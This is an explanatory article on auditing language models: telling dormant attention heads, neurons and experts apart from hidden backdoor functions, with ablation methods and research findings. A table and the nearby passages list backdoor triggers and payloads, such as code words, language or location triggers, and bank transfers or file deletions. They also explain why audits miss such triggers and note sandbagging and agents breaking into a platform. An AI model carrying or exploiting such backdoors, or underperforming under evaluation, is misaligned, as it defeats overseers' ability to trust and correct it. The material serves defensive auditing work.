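# Telling idle model components apart from hidden conditional functions

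## What an auditor has to decide about a quiet component

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain many separable parts, or components. On any given input, many of these components do nothing measurable. Much of this inactivity is ordinary, because training leaves some components useless and others handle subjects that the input doesn't touch. But whoever trains a model can also teach it a behaviour that appears only under a rare condition, and the components responsible can stay inactive until that condition occurs. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to vouch for a model that somebody else trained, observes the same inactivity in every case and has to work out its cause.

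### Components and their effects

For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every component reads from this vector and adds its output to it. A component whose output is close to zero barely changes the vector that later layers read.

Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head gives each token it can attend to a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors that it computes from those tokens. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a head's output can be near zero for more than one reason. The head may put all its weight on one token whose vector is near zero, or share the weight among several such tokens.

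A neuron is a much smaller component that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. With ReLU, the simplest such function, the neuron outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. When the neuron fires, it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that output, to the residual stream.

Only mixture-of-experts models have experts, which are parallel blocks of neurons within a layer. Each layer has many experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 per layer for each token, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). The other 120 in each layer don't run, so they contribute exactly zero to that token.

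To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it: they replace its output with zero, or with its average value, and see what changes. That gives a definition of a component's effect on a single input:

effect(c, x) = ‖ f(x) − f₋c(x) ‖

Here f(x) is the model's output on input x (such as its scores for the next token), f₋c(x) is the output with component c ablated, and the bars denote the distance between the two. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) uses a test of this form, counting a neuron as active on an input when removing it shifts the model's final representation by at least a set threshold.

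Given a threshold, a component is idle on a distribution if its effect stays below the threshold on inputs from a named source, such as Wikipedia articles. It is idle on every input if its effect stays below the threshold on anything the model can accept. A quiet component is one the auditor has found idle on the inputs tested so far, though it may be active on others.

The measured effect of removing a component depends on the value that replaces its output. If a neuron outputs 5 on every input, replacing that output with zero may disrupt all the computation that depends on it, while replacing it with its average changes nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, not a neutral one. A method from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses whichever constant harms the model's predictions least, so the average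 damage it reports is never greater than that from using zero or the average. An auditor who reports "no effect" therefore has to say which replacement produced that result.

### Three explanations for one silence

A quiet component may be idle on every input and serve no function. It may carry a rare benign function, an ordinary learned ability needed only for uncommon inputs. Or it may carry a hidden conditional function, which is behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition and that the auditor hasn't been told about. If someone planted that behaviour, it is a backdoor. The condition that switches it on is the trigger, and the behaviour is the payload.

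In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, a family of open models that use ReLU, and found that in some layers of the largest model over 70% of neurons never fired. Their count cannot distinguish between the two explanations they give, which are that these neurons can never fire or that they respond to patterns so rare that the text contained none.

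There is good evidence that some components have benign functions they rarely perform, and that they look idle when tested on the wrong inputs. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, describe a head in Llama 2-7B that contributes on code from GitHub and lies dormant on Wikipedia text. An auditor who tested only on Wikipedia would have judged it idle. *MoE Pathfinder* (2025) shows a similar pattern in an expert that the router picks often for medical questions and almost never for grade-school mathematics. Single neurons vary even more. In a fact-recall test described in *Sharing Matters* (2024), fewer than 10% of the inactive neurons stayed inactive across all the examples.

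The idea of a hidden function in a network goes back at least to *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017). In its example, a company buys a face-recognition network for its doors from a vendor who has secretly trained it to admit a spy as well as the company's staff. The company has pictures of its staff but none of the spy, so the network passes every test the company can run. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) widens the class beyond sabotage by outsiders to include models that deliberately underperform when evaluated and models that censor particular topics.

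Of the three cases, only "idle on every input" is a claim about all inputs, so a single counterexample refutes it. The other two, a rare benign function and a hidden one, both require that the component act on some input, and the effect formula does not distinguish them. They differ in what the behaviour is and whether the developer disclosed it, and ablation measures neither. Calling the behaviour a backdoor adds a claim about intent, which is even harder to establish. Haselhorst and colleagues found that two Chinese models diverged from their comparison models on politically sensitive topics, but they did not say that anyone had installed the behaviour, because their comparison could not distinguish deliberate installation from other effects of training.

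A hidden function can also be in a component that is active in normal use. *BadMoE* (2025) describes an attack that uses experts that are rarely active on a task, but *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that triggers that switch a model's output language work largely through the heads that normally handle those languages. Judging every quiet component harmless would leave a backdoor of that kind in place.

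### A worked example with two neurons

The difficulty shows up in a network small enough to check by hand. Let a ReLU neuron take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, with weights 2 and −1 and bias b:

output = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + b)

The sum 2x₁ − x₂ has a maximum of 2, at the corner where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. With b = −2.1 the total never rises above −0.1, so the neuron never fires.

If the bias is changed to −1.9, the neuron fires wherever 2x₁ − x₂ exceeds 1.9, which is a small triangle in that corner. Its sides along the edges of the square measure 0.05 and 0.1, so its area is ½ × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of the square. An auditor who draws 200 points uniformly at random has a probability of 0.9975²⁰⁰, about 61%, of missing the triangle every time and recording 200 zeros, the same result a dead neuron would give.

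The 0.25% figure also applies only when inputs are sampled at random, as the auditor does. Someone who knows about the corner can send (1, 0) and make the neuron fire every time.

An auditor can tell these two neurons apart by reading the weights, because bounding the sum takes one line of arithmetic. But in a real model x₁ and x₂ would come from earlier layers, and perhaps no text ever puts them both in that corner, in which case the second neuron is idle on every input. Its peak output is only 0.1, which might be negligible downstream or might matter a great deal if the next layer multiplies it by a thousand. The auditor also can't tell from the numbers 2, −1 and −1.9 whether the corner stands for an obscure point of grammar or for a password.

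### What can serve as a trigger

In a language model, the corner of inputs that activates a hidden function can take many forms. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) an open model that operates software tools, so that places, network addresses, languages and a formal register acted as triggers. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, reached roughly 100%, and the payload appeared on roughly 0% of inputs without the trigger. Any trigger could produce any payload. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses a trigger that combines a short code word with a minimum input length. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) studies the simplest kind of trigger, a fixed string.

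| Condition | Example of a trigger | Payload | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | The text «DEPLOY-7» before or after the request | A remark about whales, worked into a normal answer | *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* |
| Topic plus register | Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | A Voldemort quotation | Haselhorst and colleagues |
| Conjunction | The user claims a federal affiliation and also asks for a policy position | An answer slanted towards redistribution | Haselhorst and colleagues |
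| Language | French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic | A tool action, such as transferring money | Huang and colleagues |
| Location or network address | Reykjavik, or an address in one block of the internet | A tool action, such as deleting a file | Huang and colleagues |
| Length, with a code word | The input starts with "cf" and passes a set length | An output of the attacker's choosing | *MetaBackdoor* |

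The list is not complete. *Lethe* (2025) adds sentence structure, literary style, and triggers whose pieces arrive in different turns of a conversation.

These conditions defeat testing in different ways. If the condition is an arbitrary string, an auditor learns nothing from a prompt that nearly matches it. A topic is easier to detect from related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues could pick up traces of the Harry Potter backdoor from prompts that merely mentioned the books. A conjunction can go unnoticed when the auditor tests each half separately. The backdoor with the code word "cf", for example, comes from training examples in which the word alone and the length alone both lead to normal answers. A location may never appear in a typed prompt, since an agent can pick it up from its surroundings, and then the auditor has to simulate those surroundings. Position and length are easy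 to forget because they have nothing to do with meaning, yet harmless components respond to them too. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few token positions of a text.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor who can only send inputs and read the answers can stumble on a payload or confirm a guess about one. But this auditor cannot ablate components, and so cannot compute a component's effect or learn which components are quiet. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access and notes that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs. It also describes grey-box access, where the auditor sees some internal activity, such as neuron activations, without full control over it.

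With access to the weights, an auditor can apply the definitions above by ablating each component and tracing which inputs would push a silent neuron towards firing. For small enough pieces, the auditor can also do the kind of arithmetic that distinguished the two neurons. But the weights don't include a standard for what a component should be doing.

A reference model that the auditor trusts supplies part of that standard. Liu and colleagues complained in 2017 that the buyer of a network has no "golden" copy of the kind a chip tester might have for comparison. Many suspect models today are fine-tuned versions of a public model, so an auditor can compare the two. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses such a pair. Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on everyday prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. These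 comparisons depend on a clean reference, because if both models carry the same backdoor, comparing them may not reveal it.

The evidence is mixed on whether deeper access leads to better audits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an auditing game in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested an AI investigator on 56 models with implanted behaviours and found that its most effective tools were ones that only prompt the model, which outperformed tools for reading internals. The investigator identified the behaviour in 58.0% of runs with the best prompting tool, compared with 35.5% with ordinary chat.

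That result is only partly relevant to quiet components. Several of the implanted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in everyday replies and have no trigger to find. Most of the tools for reading internals measured activity on 50 generic prompts, so they would have missed a component that activates only under a rare condition.

In practice, auditors often have little choice about what access they get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can often only query leading systems, and their access depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues report that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation over six days and could not query the main model involved.

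### What a wrong verdict costs

The most serious mistake is to judge a hidden function to be idle. The model then goes into use with its payload intact. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the payloads included changing a bank password and emailing an outside party. The developer may also relax other precautions because of the audit. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their own detector does not prove that a hidden function is absent.

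If an auditor mistakes a component with a rare benign function for an idle one, the harm comes when someone deletes it. Published results disagree on how much harm this does. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, kept the most-used 75% of experts in two models and still lost more than 10% of performance. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, removed about half the experts from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and matched its original scores.

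The methods differ enough to explain some of the gap. He and colleagues ranked experts by how often the router chose them, while Salim and colleagues looked for the subset that best reproduced each layer's output. Salim and colleagues also used broad tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and they acknowledge that their general-purpose data may have favoured generalist experts over specialists. A model could lose its ability in an uncommon language or a narrow area of medicine without its scores on those tests changing.

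Mistaking a single benign function for a backdoor does less harm than missing a real one, but it can still delay a release and put a supplier under suspicion, when the cause may be only that two models learned to refuse different requests. Treating every quiet component as a suspect also creates too much work. *PRIME* (2026) reports near-zero usage for 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model. An auditor would have to investigate about 1,500 experts, in addition to any quiet attention heads and neurons.

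## Measuring whether a component is idle on a set of inputs

An auditor with 1,500 quiet experts on the list, and heads and neurons still to count, can't study each one by hand. The work has to start with a measurement that runs cheaply on every component and that another auditor could repeat. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs, and record their source, number and length. Any verdict of idleness covers only inputs like these.
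2. Run the model on them and give every component a score that costs little to compute, such as the average size of its output.
3. Set a threshold on the score, which produces a list of candidates.
4. Ablate the candidates, separately or together.
5. Measure how far the model's output moves, and compare that with the effect of ablating components picked at random.

The score is a shortcut because one run of the model is enough to score every component. Ablation is the better test, but ablating components one at a time takes a separate run for each. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 1,024 attention heads, and Rnj-1, an open model of about the same size, has 524,288 neurons.

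The auditor also has to decide how to combine results from different inputs. Suppose a component shifts the output by 10 units on one input in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.001, so almost any threshold applied to the average would class it as idle. An auditor looking for rare functions should therefore record the largest effect, and the input that caused it, alongside the average.

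### Scoring attention heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared six basic scores for heads. In the formulas below, a head's input is N tokens, numbered from 0, and A[i,j] is the attention weight from token i to token j. The value vector v[j] is what the head copies from token j. The head's output at token i is the weighted average o[i] = Σⱼ A[i,j] v[j]. Bars around a vector denote its length (norm), and τ is the threshold.

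| Score | A head is a candidate when | What the score detects |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | (1/N) Σᵢ A[i,0] > τ | Attention concentrated on the first token |
| Average entropy | (1/N) Σᵢ Ent(A[i,·]) < τ | Attention concentrated on a few tokens, whichever they are |
| First-token value norm | ‖v[0]‖ < τ | A first token with almost nothing to copy |
| Average value norm | (1/N) Σⱼ ‖v[j]‖ < τ | Value vectors that are mostly near zero |
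| Last-token output norm | ‖o[N−1]‖ < τ | A tiny output at the token where the model gives its answer |
| Average output norm | (1/N) Σᵢ ‖o[i]‖ < τ | Tiny outputs at most tokens |

Ent stands for entropy, which is low when a token gives nearly all its attention to a few others. Each score also has a relative version, the head's score divided by the average for its layer, because raw sizes vary so much with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

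Earlier work on dormant heads, including that of Guo and colleagues, used attention to the first token to identify them. Many heads send most of their attention there, whatever the token is, because attention weights must sum to 1 even when a head has nothing to add. Such a token is called an attention sink. If its value vector is close to zero, so is the head's output.

Judging whether a head is idle by its attention to the first token can fail in both directions. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a first token with a zero value vector, and the other 5% to a token whose value vector has length 40. Its output has length 2, which may be large enough to matter. A second head splits its attention evenly between two tokens with zero value vectors, so it outputs nothing. Judged by first-token attention, the first head looks like the idle one. Real models contain heads like the second.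 In the examples that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plot, OLMo-2-7B divides its attention between two sinks, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. Output norm avoids this problem because it measures the head's output directly, regardless of where the head attends.

Output norm can also mislead, because the norms in the table were measured before the model multiplies each head's output by a matrix called the output projection and adds it to the residual stream. This matrix can enlarge a small vector or make two heads' outputs cancel. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the measurement after the projection on three models and could remove a similar share of heads, 8.29% on average compared with 8.60% before it. This is reassuring for ordinary models, but a single head could still have a small output that the projection magnifies.

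### What the fourteen-model experiment found

The researchers tested 14 open models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each of the 12 scores (six basic and six relative), they tried seven thresholds that flagged up to about 30% of heads, set the flagged heads' outputs to zero, and recorded accuracy. They then found the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

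The share of components that could be removed averaged 4.61% with the first-token score and 12.18% with the best of the other scores. The gap was widest in OLMo-2-7B-DPO, a fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, at 2.14% against 20.60%. On three models, more components could be removed with the first-token score, but the difference was at most 1.17 percentage points. On two other benchmarks, the best scores allowed the removal of 21.38% (PIQA, which tests physical common sense) and 14.45% (WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution).

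The 12.18% figure is slightly inflated because it is based on comparing a single alternative with the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen on the same questions used to measure the result. However, this selection could not produce a gap as large as the one in OLMo-2, and one score, the relative version of average output norm, was the best for 8 of the 14 models.

The first-token score was also unstable across datasets. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set thresholds so that each score flagged 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. On MMLU, the first-token score flagged over 60% of the heads in layer 23, while on PIQA the flagged heads shifted to early layers, including over 50% of those in layer 3. The threshold had to rise from 0.077 on MMLU to 0.265 on PIQA. At 0.077, a head can qualify while giving the first token less than 8% of its attention on average, which is arguably too little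 to count as an attention sink.

The thresholds needed for relative output norm ranged from 0.435 to 0.473 on the three benchmarks, and the share of candidates in each layer stayed about the same. These thresholds are high enough that a head can count as inactive with an output nearly half as large as its layer's average. "Inactive" in this experiment therefore means weak enough to do without, but not necessarily silent.

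The experiment also doesn't show that any head is permanently idle. The code scores the heads afresh on every forward pass (one run of the model over an input), so it can zero a different set for each question. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 17.11% of heads were removable, or about 175 per question. That average would be the same whether the code removed the same 175 heads each time or varied the set until every head had been removed for some questions and needed for others. When the researchers fed OLMo-2 three texts at increasing lengths, heads changed between active and inactive as the context grew.

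The result therefore measures how much attention computation a typical question doesn't need. To call a particular head idle on MMLU, an auditor would need to measure its effect on all 14,042 questions and report the worst case. Permanently deleting a fixed set of heads is a harsher test. The experiment also covers only single forward passes. When a model writes a long answer, one wrongly zeroed head can corrupt a token and everything after it.

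### Counting dead neurons

Idleness seems easier to measure in ReLU neurons, because an inactive one outputs exactly zero and the auditor doesn't have to choose a threshold. The number of neurons counted as idle still depends heavily on how much text the auditor runs through the model.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model and counted active neurons over three spans: one token, a sequence of 512 tokens, and a batch of 8,192. In the last layer, 3.0% of neurons fired on a typical token, 58.0% fired somewhere in a sequence, and 95.6% fired somewhere in a batch. In the first layer, 4.1% fired on a typical token, but only 13.3% fired somewhere in a batch. The two layers look similarly idle on one token, and it takes thousands of tokens to see that the last layer uses nearly all its neurons.

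They also asked when a neuron that stays inactive for a whole batch can be considered dead. Early in training it can't, because inactive neurons can become active again. In the last layer, 12.2% of neurons were inactive in the first batch but active by the end. To test later stages, they took the neurons that were inactive for one batch at step 50,000 of a million, about 30% of the total, and masked them by setting them to zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not differ measurably from that of an unmasked run. When they masked the same number of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

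Wild and Anderson conclude that by this stage, a neuron's silence over a batch is strong evidence that it can be removed without harming the model. The evidence is weaker for an auditor, because the rest of the network had 950,000 further steps to adapt to the mask. The test therefore shows that the network could be trained without those neurons, but not that a finished model never uses them. They also measured harm by average accuracy, which would barely change if the model lost a function needed once in a million tokens.

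Voita and colleagues used far more text in 2023, and the dead neurons they found were all in the first half of the network. In those same layers, many of the live neurons respond only to a handful of tokens. For example, one fires on "weather" and its variants. The largest OPT model has 5,351 such neurons. Some of the neurons that never fired may therefore detect words missing from the test text.

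Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests that this is because they use the SiLU activation function. Training choices also affect how many neurons are inactive. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a training penalty on neuron activity leaves more than 30% of neurons silent for an entire training step of about a million tokens.

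In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) made the most careful recent count of dead neurons, using open models trained with Muon, a popular method for updating weights. They couldn't look for exact zeros, so they counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of its layer's median and its share of the update Muon would make was below 1% of the average. To calculate that share, they collected gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights) for a thousand steps while keeping the weights frozen. In Rnj-1 they found about 5,630 dead neurons, or 1.1%, mostly in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer met both conditions.

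Dewulf and colleagues repeated the count on web text, code and mathematics, and over 99% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all of them. They infer that these neurons contribute little anywhere and are not specialised for some missing kind of text. The result is good evidence against specialisation in a broad subject such as code, but much weaker evidence against a planted trigger, which would be absent from all the public datasets. They describe the count as preliminary.

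The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break a model's activity into interpretable features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls single-batch counts of dead features noisy because they often include features that are merely rare. It uses windows of ten to fifty million tokens instead.

### Removing the right thing

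Once a score has produced candidates, the auditor ablates them, and a coding mistake can ruin this step without any visible sign. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such a mistake in existing ablation code for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. The output projection has already mixed the heads at that point, so the slice contains part of every head's contribution instead of isolating one head.

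On a task of copying a repeated word sequence, Huang compared this with the correct method, which zeroes the head's output before the projection. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code would have sorted heads into idle and active almost at random. A short automatic test catches the error by checking that the intervention changes the chosen head's slice of the projection's input and nothing else.

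The value used to replace a component's output during ablation is another source of error. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes the component's average output along with its variation between inputs, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on an unrelated input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two ways that ablating a component can do damage. Deletion removes information the model was using, while spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers behave as if they were reading a different input, or one unlike anything in training. Only damage from deletion shows that the component mattered. To estimate the share of each, the paper measured the damage from replacing a component's output with the least harmful constant, on a name-completion task in GPT-2 small. For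 the median component, that damage was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from using the mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task therefore came from spoofing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see how far a given replacement goes. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, and place every replacement value v on a single scale:

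λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's outputs on the two statements, and Δ is its output on the partner statement minus its output on the current one. Setting λ = 1 leaves the model intact. At λ = 0 the component no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it gives the signal for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. For the true statement, m = 5 and Δ = −2. Replacing the output with 5 gives λ = 0, which removes only the signal. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −5, which moves the neuron three times as far from its normal output as a full reversal does. A large effect from replacing the output with zero is therefore weak evidence of what the neuron normally contributes.

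The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when a component is clearly important. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing five attention heads that matter for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Disputes arise over components near the threshold, and for these an auditor should run and report both ablations.

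Agreement between zero ablation and mean ablation doesn't show whether a component has a hidden function. If the component outputs zero on every tested input, its mean output is also zero, so the two methods are identical. They will agree whether the component is dead or its trigger was missing from the tested inputs.

### When other components make up the loss

Zero ablation tends to make components look more important than they are, but self-repair has the opposite effect. When researchers remove a component, later ones often change their output to partly compensate, so the removed component looks idle. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in *The Hydra Effect* when they removed whole attention layers and another layer compensated.

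Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads. The quantity they track is the logit of the correct next token, meaning the raw score that the model gives that token before turning scores into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to that logit. Self-repair is the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the direct effect:

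self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An auditor who looks only at the output would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later-layer heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually partial, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model produces its answer. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, even if no other component reacts.

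The cause of the rest is in dispute. Rushing and Nanda thought a single clear mechanism unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one, and that it operates before anything is removed. In their account, some later components constantly oppose an earlier signal. When the signal is removed, they oppose it less, which looks like compensating for the loss. If this is right, a component's contribution should change linearly with λ instead of jumping once the signal is lost. Across four models, 68 of the 81 components they tested responded linearly to the signal, 52 of them by opposing it, and lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at others fairly well.

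*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some support. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, on nearly every token and without any ablation. But GPT-2 lacks that pattern and still shows self-repair, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't fully explain it. The evidence for the straight-line account comes from true-or-false questions and one well-studied task in GPT-2, where three of the ten heads tested did not fit it.

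Whatever the mechanism, its strength depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, and split the outcome of removing them into exact parts:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the harm that reaches the output, and D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the gain when heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less. B is the net extra contribution to the answer from all remaining components, and N is the effect of normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the three repair terms (R, B and N) added up to 0.97 logits, of which B supplied 0.51 and R 0.32.

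Among Pythia models compared at the same loss of D = 0.5, smaller models repaired more of the loss. In the model with 410 million parameters, repair was about 0.55, so the output was slightly better than before. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss remained. A test that measured only the output would have listed the small model's retrieval heads as idle. The trend also appeared in the OPT family, but it concerns one kind of task and doesn't mean that large models never repair themselves.

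Measuring direct effects as well as the change in output exposes this kind of error, but it can miss some cases because a component that acts through later components may have no direct effect.

Testing heads one at a time can also make backups look idle. If either of two heads can supply a name, removing one changes nothing, so an auditor has to remove both to see the function. If two heads cancel each other, each looks active when tested alone, but removing both changes nothing. Testing every pair of heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 523,776 ablations, before any groups of three. Ablating the whole list of candidates at once takes less compute and exposes backups when both heads are on the list. If one of them is an active head that isn't on the list, it still compensates for the removed one.

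### Damage that an average hides

Even a correct ablation can do harm that the chosen measure doesn't detect. Accuracy, for example, changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small got 0% on the arithmetic problems, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer, which measures confidence, remained informative in both cases.

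Averaging over many questions also hides losses on particular kinds of question. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five mathematics heads lowered the model's score on word problems by about 40%, but its general score by only about 1%. The 1% allowance in the fourteen-model experiment has the same weakness. One percentage point of MMLU is about 140 questions, which is more than half of an average-sized subject. Even more answers could have changed, since new correct answers offset new mistakes. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work on compressed models in which accuracy barely moved while many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

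An auditor also needs to know how large an effect must be to be meaningful, and can judge this by comparing it with the effects of randomly chosen heads. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples, then measured them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. An effect of 0.05 on that task would therefore not distinguish a head from one picked at random.

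Claims that a head is active on one task and idle on another need even more evidence. Huang's five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic by 0.139, but random sets of heads showed a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. In a larger rerun, the gap shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched or exceeded it 27% of the time.

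## Interpreting attention sinks

Heads that are idle on an auditor's test inputs often put nearly all their attention on a sink, usually the first token. But a head that acts only under a rare condition needs the same mechanism to stay inactive the rest of the time, so the pattern can appear in both useless and conditional heads.

### How a sink silences a head

At each token, a head computes a score for every token it can attend to. The score is the dot product of two vectors, the current token's query and the other token's key. A function called softmax then turns the scores s into weights:

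weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Softmax exponentiates a head's attention scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights sum to 1 and cannot all be zero. Lowering all the scores by the same amount changes nothing, because the division cancels it. If all the scores are equal, the head adds the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream. To add almost nothing, the head can give a very high score to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

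Suppose a head can attend to a start token with value vector (0, 0.1) and to three words with value vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2).

| Scores for start token and words 1, 2, 3 | Weight on start token | Head's output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | (1.50, 1.53) | 2.14 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.999 | (0.00, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| 8, 0, 12, 0 | 0.018 | (0.00, 3.93) | 3.93 |

The head is dormant with the second set of scores. It is fully active with the third, because the second word now scores 12. A different input is enough to change the scores, so the head's parameters can be the same in both cases.

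*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key is shorter than the keys of other tokens but points in nearly the same direction as their queries, so the dot product is still large. The key works like a constant added to the first token's score. Which word comes first hardly matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each vocabulary item in first position in seven models. At least 98% of the items developed massive activations, a few extremely large values in the residual stream that usually accompany sinks.

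A sink can also weaken as the text gets longer. If the head in the example could attend to 3,000 words with a score of 0, rather than just three such words, the start token's weight would fall to about one half, and the head would begin to write the average of those words. Real heads may have wider gaps between scores, but in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) expect such sharp patterns to disperse eventually as the context lengthens. An auditor who tests only short prompts could therefore miss a head that becomes active simply because the text is long.

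### How training produces a sink

Guo and colleagues reproduced sinks in a model small enough to analyse, using a task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random from a fixed table of character-pair probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the previous one, so "h" followed by "t" leads to another "h". These three characters are triggers because they switch a function on, but the function is not deliberately hidden.

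Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head and one block of neurons. The neurons learned the table of pairs, and the head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head is in what they call its active phase and attends to the preceding character. At other characters, it is in its dormant phase and attends to the start token. Zeroing the head left unchanged the predictions after ordinary characters but made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing.

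The start token's value vector had also become much smaller than the others, an effect known as a value-state drain. Guo and colleagues explain the sink and the drain as reinforcing each other:

1. The neurons already predict what follows an ordinary character, so anything the head copies from earlier characters makes the prediction worse. Training therefore moves the head's attention to the start token, whose value vector does less harm.
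2. Once the start token receives most of the weight, its own value vector is the main source of the remaining error, so training shrinks it.
3. A smaller value vector makes attending to the start token safer still, and its score rises further.

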